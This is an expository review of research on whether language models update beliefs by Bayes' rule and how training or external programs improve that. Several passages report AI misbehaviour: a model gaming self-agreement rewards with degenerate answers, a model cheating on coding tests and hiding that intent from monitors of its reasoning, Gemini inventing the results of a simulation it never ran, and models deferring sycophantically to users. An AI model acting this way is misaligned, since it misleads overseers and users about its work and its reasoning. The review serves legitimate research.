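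When a model was trained with a reward for agreement among its own samples, the reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which guaranteed perfect agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions. A model asked how much sucrose to dissolve correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. All its samples agreed, so both answers earned the full reward.

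The problem can also arise on a single question. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time when asked for Australia's capital. If training rewards the majority answer, "Sydney" becomes more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this reward, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100% whether or not it is right. Training would make the error stable and remove the disagreement between answers that a user could have taken as a warning.

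That proof treats each question separately, so it can't explain why the method works as well as it does at first. Each training update combines adjustments from many questions. Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change an update makes to the model's output on that question. Right labels tend to push the model in a common direction, while unrelated wrong labels push it in different directions and largely cancel out.

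One experiment reversed some of the correct labels and compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the original. A score of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Reversing 30% of the labels at random left the score at about 1. When the labels were chosen by a rule based on answer length, reversing 20% lowered the score to 0.29 and reversing about 31% lowered it to −0.13. Errors with a shared pattern can therefore do more damage than a larger number of unrelated errors, and errors from a widespread misconception would probably have such a pattern.

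Correct labels still worked better. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on a standard mathematics test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with self-reward and to 84.5% with the answer key. These runs were also too short to rule out a later collapse. They used 5,120 problems in total, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model had gone through at least 6,400, counting repeats, when its accuracy began to fall.

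Several safeguards can delay or prevent a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues had some success with taking the majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model and with training only on the easiest third of the problems. They could also stop training near the peak by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority-vote training failed on three Qwen models but stayed stable when rephrased versions of the questions helped to determine the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers under such safeguards. The model would therefore still be rewarded for an error that it repeats when a question is rephrased.

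### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised such statements heavily, it learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The researchers advise against putting strong training pressure directly on models' written reasoning.

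## Whether language models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule specifies how far evidence should shift a belief, so researchers can compare that with how far a model's belief actually shifts. The comparison depends on what they count as a belief.

### What counts as a belief

Studies of updating don't depend on whether language models have beliefs in the way people do. They treat a belief as a probability that researchers can obtain from the model, usually in one of three ways:

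- *Token probabilities.* The researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer, such as "A" or "B".
- *Stated percentages.* The model writes down how likely it thinks a claim is.
- *Repeated samples.* The researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers.

The three measures can differ. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" in 95 of 100 samples but write "80%" when asked how sure it is.

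Even a small change in how researchers ask a model for probabilities can alter how closely it appears to follow Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) used models' stated priors and likelihoods to calculate the posteriors Bayes' rule implied, then compared these with the posteriors the models stated. Claude Haiku 4.5's typical error was 27 percentage points when it gave percentages directly, and 50 points when it estimated how many times out of ten it would call the claim true. For GPT-4o-mini, the errors were 20 and 42 points.

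Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They trained simple classifiers to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the model's activity just before it moved. For four of the five kinds of hidden fact, the classifiers were more accurate than the models' stated guesses.

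These classifiers learn from the true answers, so they show what information is present, but the model may not use it. In one type of game, choosing the best move according to the classifier's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time.

### Three tests

The first test uses bets to check for coherence. If a person's probabilities break the rules of probability, someone can offer them a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found one in the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In separate chats, the model gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and all other candidates together a 55% chance. Someone who trusted both figures would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a Democrat wins, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if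 anyone else does. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they would spend $1.05 to get $1 back.

The second test compares a model's updated belief with a posterior the researchers computed. In one problem by Filbry and colleagues, an invented protein belongs to one of four classes, each with a prior probability of 25%. A measurement of −1.47 practically rules out two of the classes. That value is 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, the two remaining classes, so the posterior odds are 29 to 1 and the probability of Xylocorein is 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 64.3% when it had to reply without written reasoning.

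To score a whole set of probabilities, Filbry and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the correct posterior probability of each possibility and q is the model's. The divergence is zero if p and q agree on every possibility, and it is about 0.32 in the protein example. It becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that may well be true. This is a serious mistake because later evidence can hardly bring back a possibility that the model has almost ruled out.

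The martingale property provides the third test, which doesn't require a known posterior. Take the verifier from the earlier example, which passes 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, and an answer with a 70% chance of being right. The answer passes with a probability of 76.5%, which raises the belief to 82.4%. It fails with a probability of 23.5%, which lowers the belief to 29.8%. The average of the two outcomes is

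0.765 × 82.4% + 0.235 × 29.8% = 70%

A Bayesian reasoner can expect a check to change its confidence in a claim, but it can't expect the check to raise or lower that confidence on average. If it expects its confidence to average 75% after the check, its confidence should already be 75%.

### Incoherence between chats

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5 32B. They wrote ten sets of questions about future events for each of three rules:

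- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- A narrower claim can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it.
- Two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability.

When each question had its own chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

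The models did much better when the related questions came one after another in the same chat. Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the sets and Gemma in one of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but have no lasting shared record to keep separate chats consistent. In a single chat, a model that has just given an event a 35% chance can use that figure and subtract it from 100%. The two answers are then consistent with each other, but they may still be inaccurate.

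The figures for separate chats probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest difference as a violation, and they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so random variation alone could produce some violations. Some pairs of questions also didn't describe the same event. One was whether Nvidia's share price would close below $100, and its supposed equivalent was whether the price would dip under $100, which could happen during the day even if the price recovered by the close. But some gaps are probably too large to come from small variations. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, a total of 123%.

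### Posteriors with and without written reasoning

Filbry and colleagues then tested how well models update as evidence builds up. They used two tasks:

- *Twenty questions.* The model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The researchers also ask it how likely each answer would be for each animal, and compute a posterior from those figures. This tests whether the model's updates agree with its own likelihoods.
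- *ProteinWorld.* The model tries to identify an invented protein by choosing experiments and reading the results. The prompt supplies the prior and the exact probability distributions, so there is one correct posterior.

Each task had 40 runs. Without written reasoning, all five open models tested made large errors on both tasks after only a few pieces of evidence. These errors matter in practice because a model chooses poor questions when it has a poor estimate of the information it already has. By the end, the models gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than did an ideal Bayesian reasoner that chose its own questions.

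Three of the five models could also reason at length, which greatly improved their updates. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their divergence from the correct posterior was close to zero regardless of the number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal reasoner. In the example above, its answer rose from 64.3% to the correct 96.7%. In twenty questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

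Most of the remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model ran out of tokens before finishing. Models often rechecked a correct posterior for thousands of tokens. The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied behaved similarly, and their reflections rarely changed an answer.

Reasoning wasn't enough for a harder version of ProteinWorld, in which no formula gives the posterior. The usual approach is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random examples and counts how often they match the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this approach without a hint, but it couldn't run code. In one case, it described a simulation it had not run and invented the results. When told not to simulate, it used rough approximations instead. When it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per class. The table shows its answers.

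| Class | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

The second column is as worrying as the first because the model assigned zero probability to two classes that together had a probability of 42%. Across all 40 runs, access to code brought the divergence close to zero and let Gemini match the ideal reasoner.

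Filbry and colleagues conclude that models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates in scientific discovery. The ProteinWorld results support a narrower claim, because the task supplies the prior and the likelihoods, and the model only has to set up and carry out a calculation. A scientist usually has to judge, without a formula, how probable a result would be if a theory were false. Twenty questions is closer to this situation, but it checks a model only against its own likelihoods, which may be wrong. The team also tested only Gemini with code.

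### Do larger models update better?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models trained only to continue text, with no later training as chatbots. In one example, they measured how probable "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" were as continuations of "My favourite author is", before and after adding the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They also measured how probable that sentence was after each author's name, which gave the likelihood ratio.

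In terms of log odds, Bayes' rule is an addition, and the expected change is the log of the likelihood ratio. Imran and colleagues compared expected and observed changes in log odds in 6,460 cases, and called the correlation between them the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

The coefficient rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Qwen2.5 14B. Across the models tested, its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906. Larger models also updated their beliefs in the right direction more often.

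A model can have a high coefficient and still update by the wrong amount. A model whose log odds always changed by half as much as they should would have a perfect coefficient of 1, but given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, it would go from 50% to 75% instead of the correct 90%. All the models updated too little. For the ten whose figures the paper lists, the slope of observed against expected changes was between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would be correct. Imran and colleagues don't know why, though the shortfall was related to how improbable the evidence sentences were.

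Studies that measure the size of errors have found less benefit from scale. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to Imran and colleagues. Atwell and colleagues found no clear effect of model size either. When models stated percentages directly, Mistral 7B had a typical error of 45 percentage points, compared with about 30 for two smaller Llama models.

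The models that Imran and colleagues tested all had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering. Filbry and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that on simple ProteinWorld problems they made large errors without reasoning and almost none with it. How performance changes with size in models that don't reason is therefore a poor guide to what current reasoning models can do.

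### Reasoning that strengthens a first opinion

Most questions people ask have no computable posterior. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests reasoning on open-ended questions using the martingale property, which is violated if the initial opinion predicts the direction of the updates. The paper defines belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing opinion, whatever the evidence.

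They had a language model, usually GPT-4o, read each stage of another model's reasoning and rate the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They then fitted a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, and a Bayesian reasoner should have a score of zero. Suppose the score is 0.1 and β₀ is −0.05. A belief of 80% then rises by three percentage points on average, and a belief of 20% falls by three. If this continued for five steps, the 80% belief would reach about 98% even if the reasoning produced no new information.

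He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question:

- *Forecasting*: questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, two websites for predicting events
- *Disputed opinions*: posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views
- *Paper review*: whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews

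When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. It averaged 0.103 on disputed opinions, 0.086 on paper review and 0.037 on forecasting. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly helped: the average was 0.072, compared with 0.075 without a special prompt. The three negative scores all came from paper review with a prompt that told the model to stick to its initial opinion, so this instruction sometimes had the opposite effect.

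He et al. also had two copies of a model debate each question. In forecasting, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. In paper review, however, 11 of the 18 were significantly positive, so debate does not solve the problem in every domain.

In forecasting, higher Martingale Scores went with worse predictions. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. For step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero went with predictions slightly more accurate than that baseline, and a score of 0.04 went with less accurate ones. They found no such link in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers. They describe the link in forecasting as causal,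 but it comes from comparing different models and prompts, so some other difference between those set-ups could explain both the entrenchment and the errors.

A positive score can also result from an overly cautious first estimate rather than faulty reasoning. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of only 60% to each claim in a group of which 90% are true. Sound reasoning will then raise most of those probabilities, so the change will be predictable. This probably doesn't explain the forecasting results, since correcting overly cautious estimates should have improved the predictions.

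Random errors by the judging model can't explain the positive scores either. If the judge rates an initial belief too high, the change that follows looks too small, which lowers the score. But a judge that mistook longer arguments for stronger beliefs could raise it. Two people who rated a small sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but they might have made the same mistake.

### Beliefs that drift and then settle

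Entrenchment develops as a model argues for an answer. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly without giving arguments, writing one letter per line. Each new answer followed the earlier ones in the same text. The model's own answers provide no new information about the question, so its belief should not drift in any direction on average.

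In an example with Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities of the options drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues suggest that the growing list of answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty. If the list contains only one letter, the model keeps repeating it, and if the list is mixed, the model keeps varying its answers. They note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

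The drift was much smaller when the researchers first collected five answers in the ordinary way, each generated independently, and put these "seed answers" at the start of the list. The table shows Llama's accuracy when it answered directly and when the researchers used the settled frequencies in its long lists of answers.

| Test | Direct answer | Settled, no seeds | Settled, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
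| TinyMMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |

Without seeds, the settled belief was much less accurate than the model's direct answer. One possible reason is that the prompt's format example, a varied list of letters, may have encouraged the model to vary its answers. Kim and colleagues, however, believe that models used the example only for its layout. With five seeds, accuracy rose to about the level of a direct answer, so settling the belief made it steadier but no more accurate.

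The effect on calibration was also mixed, although a public summary of *From Drift to Coherence* states that the stabilised probabilities "drastically improve uncertainty calibration". With five seeds and no further training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 25 to 13 points on TinyMMLU, stayed at about 13 on AI2-ARC and rose from 11 to 20 on CommonsenseQA. Another measure, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, improved on all three tests.

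A settled belief can still be wrong. The model that always answers "Sydney" satisfies the martingale property if it is equally sure every time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness".

### Weaker updating as a game goes on

In many conversations, evidence arrives gradually. Sobotka and colleagues studied this with games in which a model had to work out what kind of opponent it faced. Suppose one kind of opponent plays move A 80% of the time and another plays it 20% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the model should multiply by four the odds that it faces the first kind, whether in the second round or the twelfth.

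They used classifiers to read the models' beliefs from their internal activity, and calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient of those beliefs for each round. The coefficient fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the repeated game, and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon, a word game with a hidden impostor. Llama 3.1 70B at first changed its beliefs by about the right amount and later by too little. The updates in the models' stated beliefs started out less Bayesian and also got worse.

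Part of the decline may come from the measure. As a belief approaches 0% or 100%, a small error in reading it becomes a large error in the log odds, which lowers the correlation. But other evidence suggests that the models used the history unevenly. In Llama, the classifiers recovered the opponent's first and most recent moves most easily and those in the middle least easily. An opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and the end and cheating in between.

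The models in the main tests had to reply with only their next move, so they could not write out a calculation. Gemma's success in ProteinWorld suggests that reasoning could prevent much of the decline, at least when the rules specify the likelihoods.

### Too much weight on contrary advice

Models can also change their beliefs too much. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice attributed to another model along with its stated accuracy, and then answered again. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its opinion and accuracy. They measured the models' beliefs using token probabilities, adjusted to match the models' actual accuracy.

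Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The prior odds are 3 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.7. The posterior odds are therefore 9 to 7, a probability of about 56%. The model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer far too readily when the researchers hid its first answer. The table shows the confidence level below which it usually followed contrary advice.

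| Adviser's accuracy | Bayes' rule: switch below | Gemma: usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question has a likelihood ratio of 1, so under Bayes' rule it should not change the model's confidence. Gemma still tended to follow such advice unless its confidence in its own answer was above 77%.

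On average, contrary advice changed Gemma's belief 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supportive advice changed it about 1.1 times as much. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as the model being especially sensitive to contradiction. Some of the difference could arise even if the model overweighted all advice equally, because a belief that is already high can't rise much further. In the example above, squaring the likelihood ratio for both kinds of advice would make the change about 2.1 times too large for contrary advice and 1.5 times too large for supportive advice.

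Gemma switched its answer after contrary advice in 39% of cases when its first answer was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden. With no advice, showing Gemma its first answer left its confidence 21 points too high on average, although the answer added no new information. Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. When it was shown both its answer and contrary advice, the two errors largely cancelled out, and its confidence was only about nine points too high even though it had weighted both wrongly. GPT-4o also favoured its visible answers and gave contrary advice too much weight.

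These results seem to conflict with findings that models update too little, but the difference may come from the kind of evidence the models were given. Imran and colleagues and Sobotka and colleagues used clues that the model had to interpret, such as a reading preference or an opponent's move, whereas Kumaran and colleagues used advice that named an answer, which a model can follow without inference. The studies also used different models and measured beliefs differently, so this explanation needs a direct test.

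### Deference to the user

Language models tend to agree with users too readily, which is called sycophancy. But a change of belief after a user states an opinion isn't necessarily sycophantic, because the opinion may be evidence. To separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence, Atwell and colleagues compared three versions of the same question. One contained no opinion, one reported what a named third party believed, and one used the words "I believe". If the model knows nothing about either person's expertise, the second and third versions provide the same evidence and should have the same effect.

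The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The table shows how far each reported change in log odds would move a belief that starts at 50%.

| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
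| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

The small Llama models deferred almost entirely to the user and ignored the third party. GPT-4o-mini responded to any opinion, and only a small part of the change depended on whose opinion it was. A test without the third party would have made GPT-4o-mini look more sycophantic than it was.

Atwell and colleagues also measured whether deference moved models further from the posteriors implied by their own priors and likelihoods. It had no consistent effect. The error rose by about four points for Llama 3.2 3B, fell by one for GPT-4o-mini and barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5. In cases where a model had already moved too far and then moved further towards the user's opinion, the error rose, as it almost inevitably would. In cases where the model had moved too little, deference usually reduced the error. For example, if a belief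 should be 80% and the model is at 65%, a user's unsupported opinion may push it to 75%. That is closer to the right value, but the opinion would have moved the model just as far if the user had been wrong.

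## Teaching or helping models to update correctly

Researchers have tried two ways to bring language models closer to Bayes' rule. One is to train the model on examples of good updating. The other is to leave the model unchanged and have an ordinary program keep track of the probabilities.

### Training on educated guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner, including its wrong guesses. The task was to recommend flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model saw the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommended one. It then learned which flight the user preferred. The user never stated any preferences, so the model had to infer them from these choices.

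The simulation had only 624 possible users, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. This program, the Bayesian Assistant, first treats all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely, then updates their probabilities after each choice. Tested on new flights, it picked the user's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most language models hardly improved over the rounds. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, while random guessing would score 33%. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

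Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways, both using only flight recommendations. In *oracle teaching*, the model imitated an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In *Bayesian teaching*, it imitated the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the last round, averaged over the three models.

| Task | No extra training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
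|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 59% | 73% |
| Hotels | 38% | 52% | 63% |
| Web shopping | 52% | 63% | 71% |

Models learn better from educated guesses than from right answers, probably because the right answer in an early round depends on preferences that the conversation has not yet revealed, so the model can only match it by luck. The model can learn how the Bayesian Assistant's guess follows from the evidence, because that evidence is also available to the model.

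The shopping result matters most in practice because that task used descriptions of real products, and the range of possible preferences was too large for anyone to easily write a Bayesian Assistant for it. Still, all three tasks required the model to infer what someone likes from what they choose, so the results don't show that the skill carries over to other kinds of evidence.

### As Bayesian as their beliefs allow

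Qiu and colleagues trained their models to assign a higher probability to the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, but never showed them the probabilities behind those recommendations. The models could therefore imitate the recommendations without having anything like the Assistant's beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for those beliefs inside the trained models.

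In the main tests, on Gemma 2 9B, the model with Bayesian teaching agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model with oracle teaching. Its errors were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the models' beliefs about the user from their internal activity, then gave those beliefs to a program that calculated the best recommendation. For the model with Bayesian teaching, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 84% to 86%. That model already used almost all of the belief information the classifiers could find, so most of its remaining errors seemed to come from the beliefs themselves. For the model with oracle teaching, the program raised agreement from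 69% to 78%, so that model held useful information that it wasn't using.

The classifiers may have missed some of the information encoded in the models. The beliefs were spread over many layers and positions in the text, and Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers' readings could be noisy. If so, the models' beliefs may be better than they appear, and some of the remaining errors may come from how the models use them.

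To test whether the beliefs affect the recommendations, the researchers recorded the activity typical of a particular preference, such as one for low prices, and blended it into other conversations. They scored whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should, weighting both cases equally. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 77%, and the other scored 52%, close to chance. Transplanting the first model's beliefs into the second raised the second's score to 61%. Better beliefs therefore explain part of the first model's advantage, and the rest seems to come from using them better.

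### Training a model to write its beliefs down

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, also trained a model to imitate a Bayesian program, but their program chose its own questions. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate only the program's actions, and another to write out the program's current beliefs before each action.

| Task | Before training | Actions only | Beliefs and actions | Bayesian program |
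|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out three hidden logic circuits | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Finding the user's favourite among 40 films | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Guessing a secret word (average attempts) | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing beliefs down made little difference on the circuits, where the answers to the model's questions make up most of the solution. It helped greatly with films, where the model has to combine ten answers into an estimate of the user's taste and then score every film. The model trained on actions alone asked fairly good questions about films. A program that worked out the best recommendation from the answers to those questions recovered much of the lost accuracy.

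The skill didn't transfer when Li and colleagues trained the model on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. The model did about as badly as before training, and in one case worse. This is consistent with the results of Qiu and colleagues, because hotels and flights are much more similar than logic circuits and word games.

Models can also be trained on the whole posterior, rather than only the final choice. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent scenarios, such as a series of sports matches, and to write a program for each that computes the probability of every possible answer. Training two small models on these probabilities improved their estimates on new types of scenario and their calibration on outside tests.

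However, the programs contain the language model's own assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the programs' posteriors less closely than the untrained Llama 3 8B did. Gemini may reason poorly about uncertainty, or it may have made different but equally reasonable assumptions about the scenarios.

### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

BED-LLM leaves the model unchanged and puts a program in charge of the questioning. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tested it mainly on the game of twenty questions. Each round has five steps:

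1. The model lists hypotheses. The program discards any that conflict with earlier answers and gives the rest equal probability.
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question, the model estimates how likely a "yes" would be under each hypothesis.
4. The program calculates how informative each question should be and asks the best one.
5. The program records the answer and returns to step 1.

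The calculation in step 4 uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p of "yes", it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is

H(average p) − average H(p)

The first term measures how uncertain the answer is now. The second measures how uncertain it would still be if the true hypothesis were known. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict given the true hypothesis.

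Suppose four animals remain, each with a probability of 25%. The percentages below are the model's estimates of the chance of a "yes".

| Question | Eagle | Bat | Dog | Dolphin | First term | Second term | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it fly? | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Does it live in the sea? | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Is it over five years old? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

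The program asks whether the animal can fly, and the answer is "yes". By Bayes' rule, the eagle and the bat now have a probability of 47.5% each, and the dog and the dolphin 2.5% each. BED-LLM uses a cruder update. It drops any hypothesis under which the answer was too improbable, here the dog and the dolphin, and gives the others equal probability. The model can then add new candidates, such as an owl. *BALAR* (2026) describes a system that follows Bayes' rule more closely. The model supplies only verbal labels for the priors and likelihoods, and a program does all the updating.

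Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM with six models, including GPT-4o, on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. They also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the average success rates over all 18 combinations of model and category:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model asks its own questions | 30% |
| Model writes down its thinking before each question | 40% |
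| Full BED-LLM | 71% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 27% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question | 39% |
| BED-LLM without the second term of the formula | 58% |

Without the check against earlier answers, the method did slightly worse than letting the model ask questions freely. A formula for choosing questions is of little use if the candidates it relies on contradict earlier answers. In one game, the answers had established that the person was male and associated with civil rights, yet GPT-4o-mini's 15 candidates included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

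### Whether reasoning models still need the program

The models in those tests are now old. When Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison on 40 animals with three recent open reasoning models, BED-LLM had no consistent advantage over a single prompt. The prompt told the model to list up to ten animals that fit the answers so far, propose up to ten questions, calculate the information gain of each and ask the best one. The models therefore still followed a procedure much like BED-LLM's, but did so in their own reasoning.

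This is good evidence that a capable model can keep track of the evidence in a short game. Animals are an easy case, though, because models have a lot of information about them and most questions have a clear answer. In a medical diagnosis or a long investigation, the likelihoods would be less certain and there would be more evidence to track.

Using a program also requires extra computation. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that such methods have to maintain beliefs and evaluate questions repeatedly while the system is in use. With 20 hypotheses and ten possible questions, the model has to estimate 200 probabilities before it asks anything.

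Filbry and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs, with fewer restrictions on how the model updates them. Their reasons are that a record would keep a model's answers consistent between separate chats and that people can inspect it. The single prompt required the model to return only its question, so a user would not see which animals it was considering. With a written list, a user could notice that every candidate is a bird, or that bats are listed as unable to fly, and correct the mistake.

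A record is useful for oversight only if the model's decisions follow from it. In the film task, Li and colleagues' trained model almost always recommended the film with the highest score on its own written list. Qiu and colleagues had a program calculate recommendations from the preferences their trained models stated. This generally worked better than using the models' own recommendations, which suggests that training and an external program can complement each other.

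### When the truth is not on the list

Neither approach protects against bad inputs. Suppose the animal in the earlier example is a moth, which is not one of the candidates. The user says that it can fly, which leaves the eagle and the bat at 47.5% each, and then that it is not a mammal. If the model gives a 95% chance of "yes" to the mammal question for each of the three mammals and 5% for the eagle, Bayes' rule raises the eagle to 94.5%. The system is now almost certain of a wrong answer, even though the user's answers were true and the calculations were correct.

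More evidence can't fix this under Bayes' rule alone, because a hypothesis missing from the list has a prior probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. But more evidence can reveal that something is wrong. In this example, the model might give the answer "no feathers" a 5% chance if the animal was an eagle and a 95% chance if it was any of the mammals on the list. Overall, it would then have given that answer a probability of only about 10%. If the user gives that answer, and more surprises like it follow, the model has reason to look for new hypotheses.

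BED-LLM and the version of twenty questions used by Filbry and colleagues add new hypotheses in every round, which departs from strict Bayesian updating. Adding hypotheses works only if the model eventually generates the right one. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 guesses from a model partway through a game about famous people, most were the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Asking for a varied list helps, but it can't supply a possibility that the model hasn't learned.

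A model that keeps its own list of possible answers can also drop the correct one by mistake. In about 2% of the word games played by the models that Li and colleagues trained, the model wrongly removed the secret word from its written list, then repeated one wrong guess until it ran out of attempts. The training examples never included a faulty list, so the model had not learned how to recover from one.

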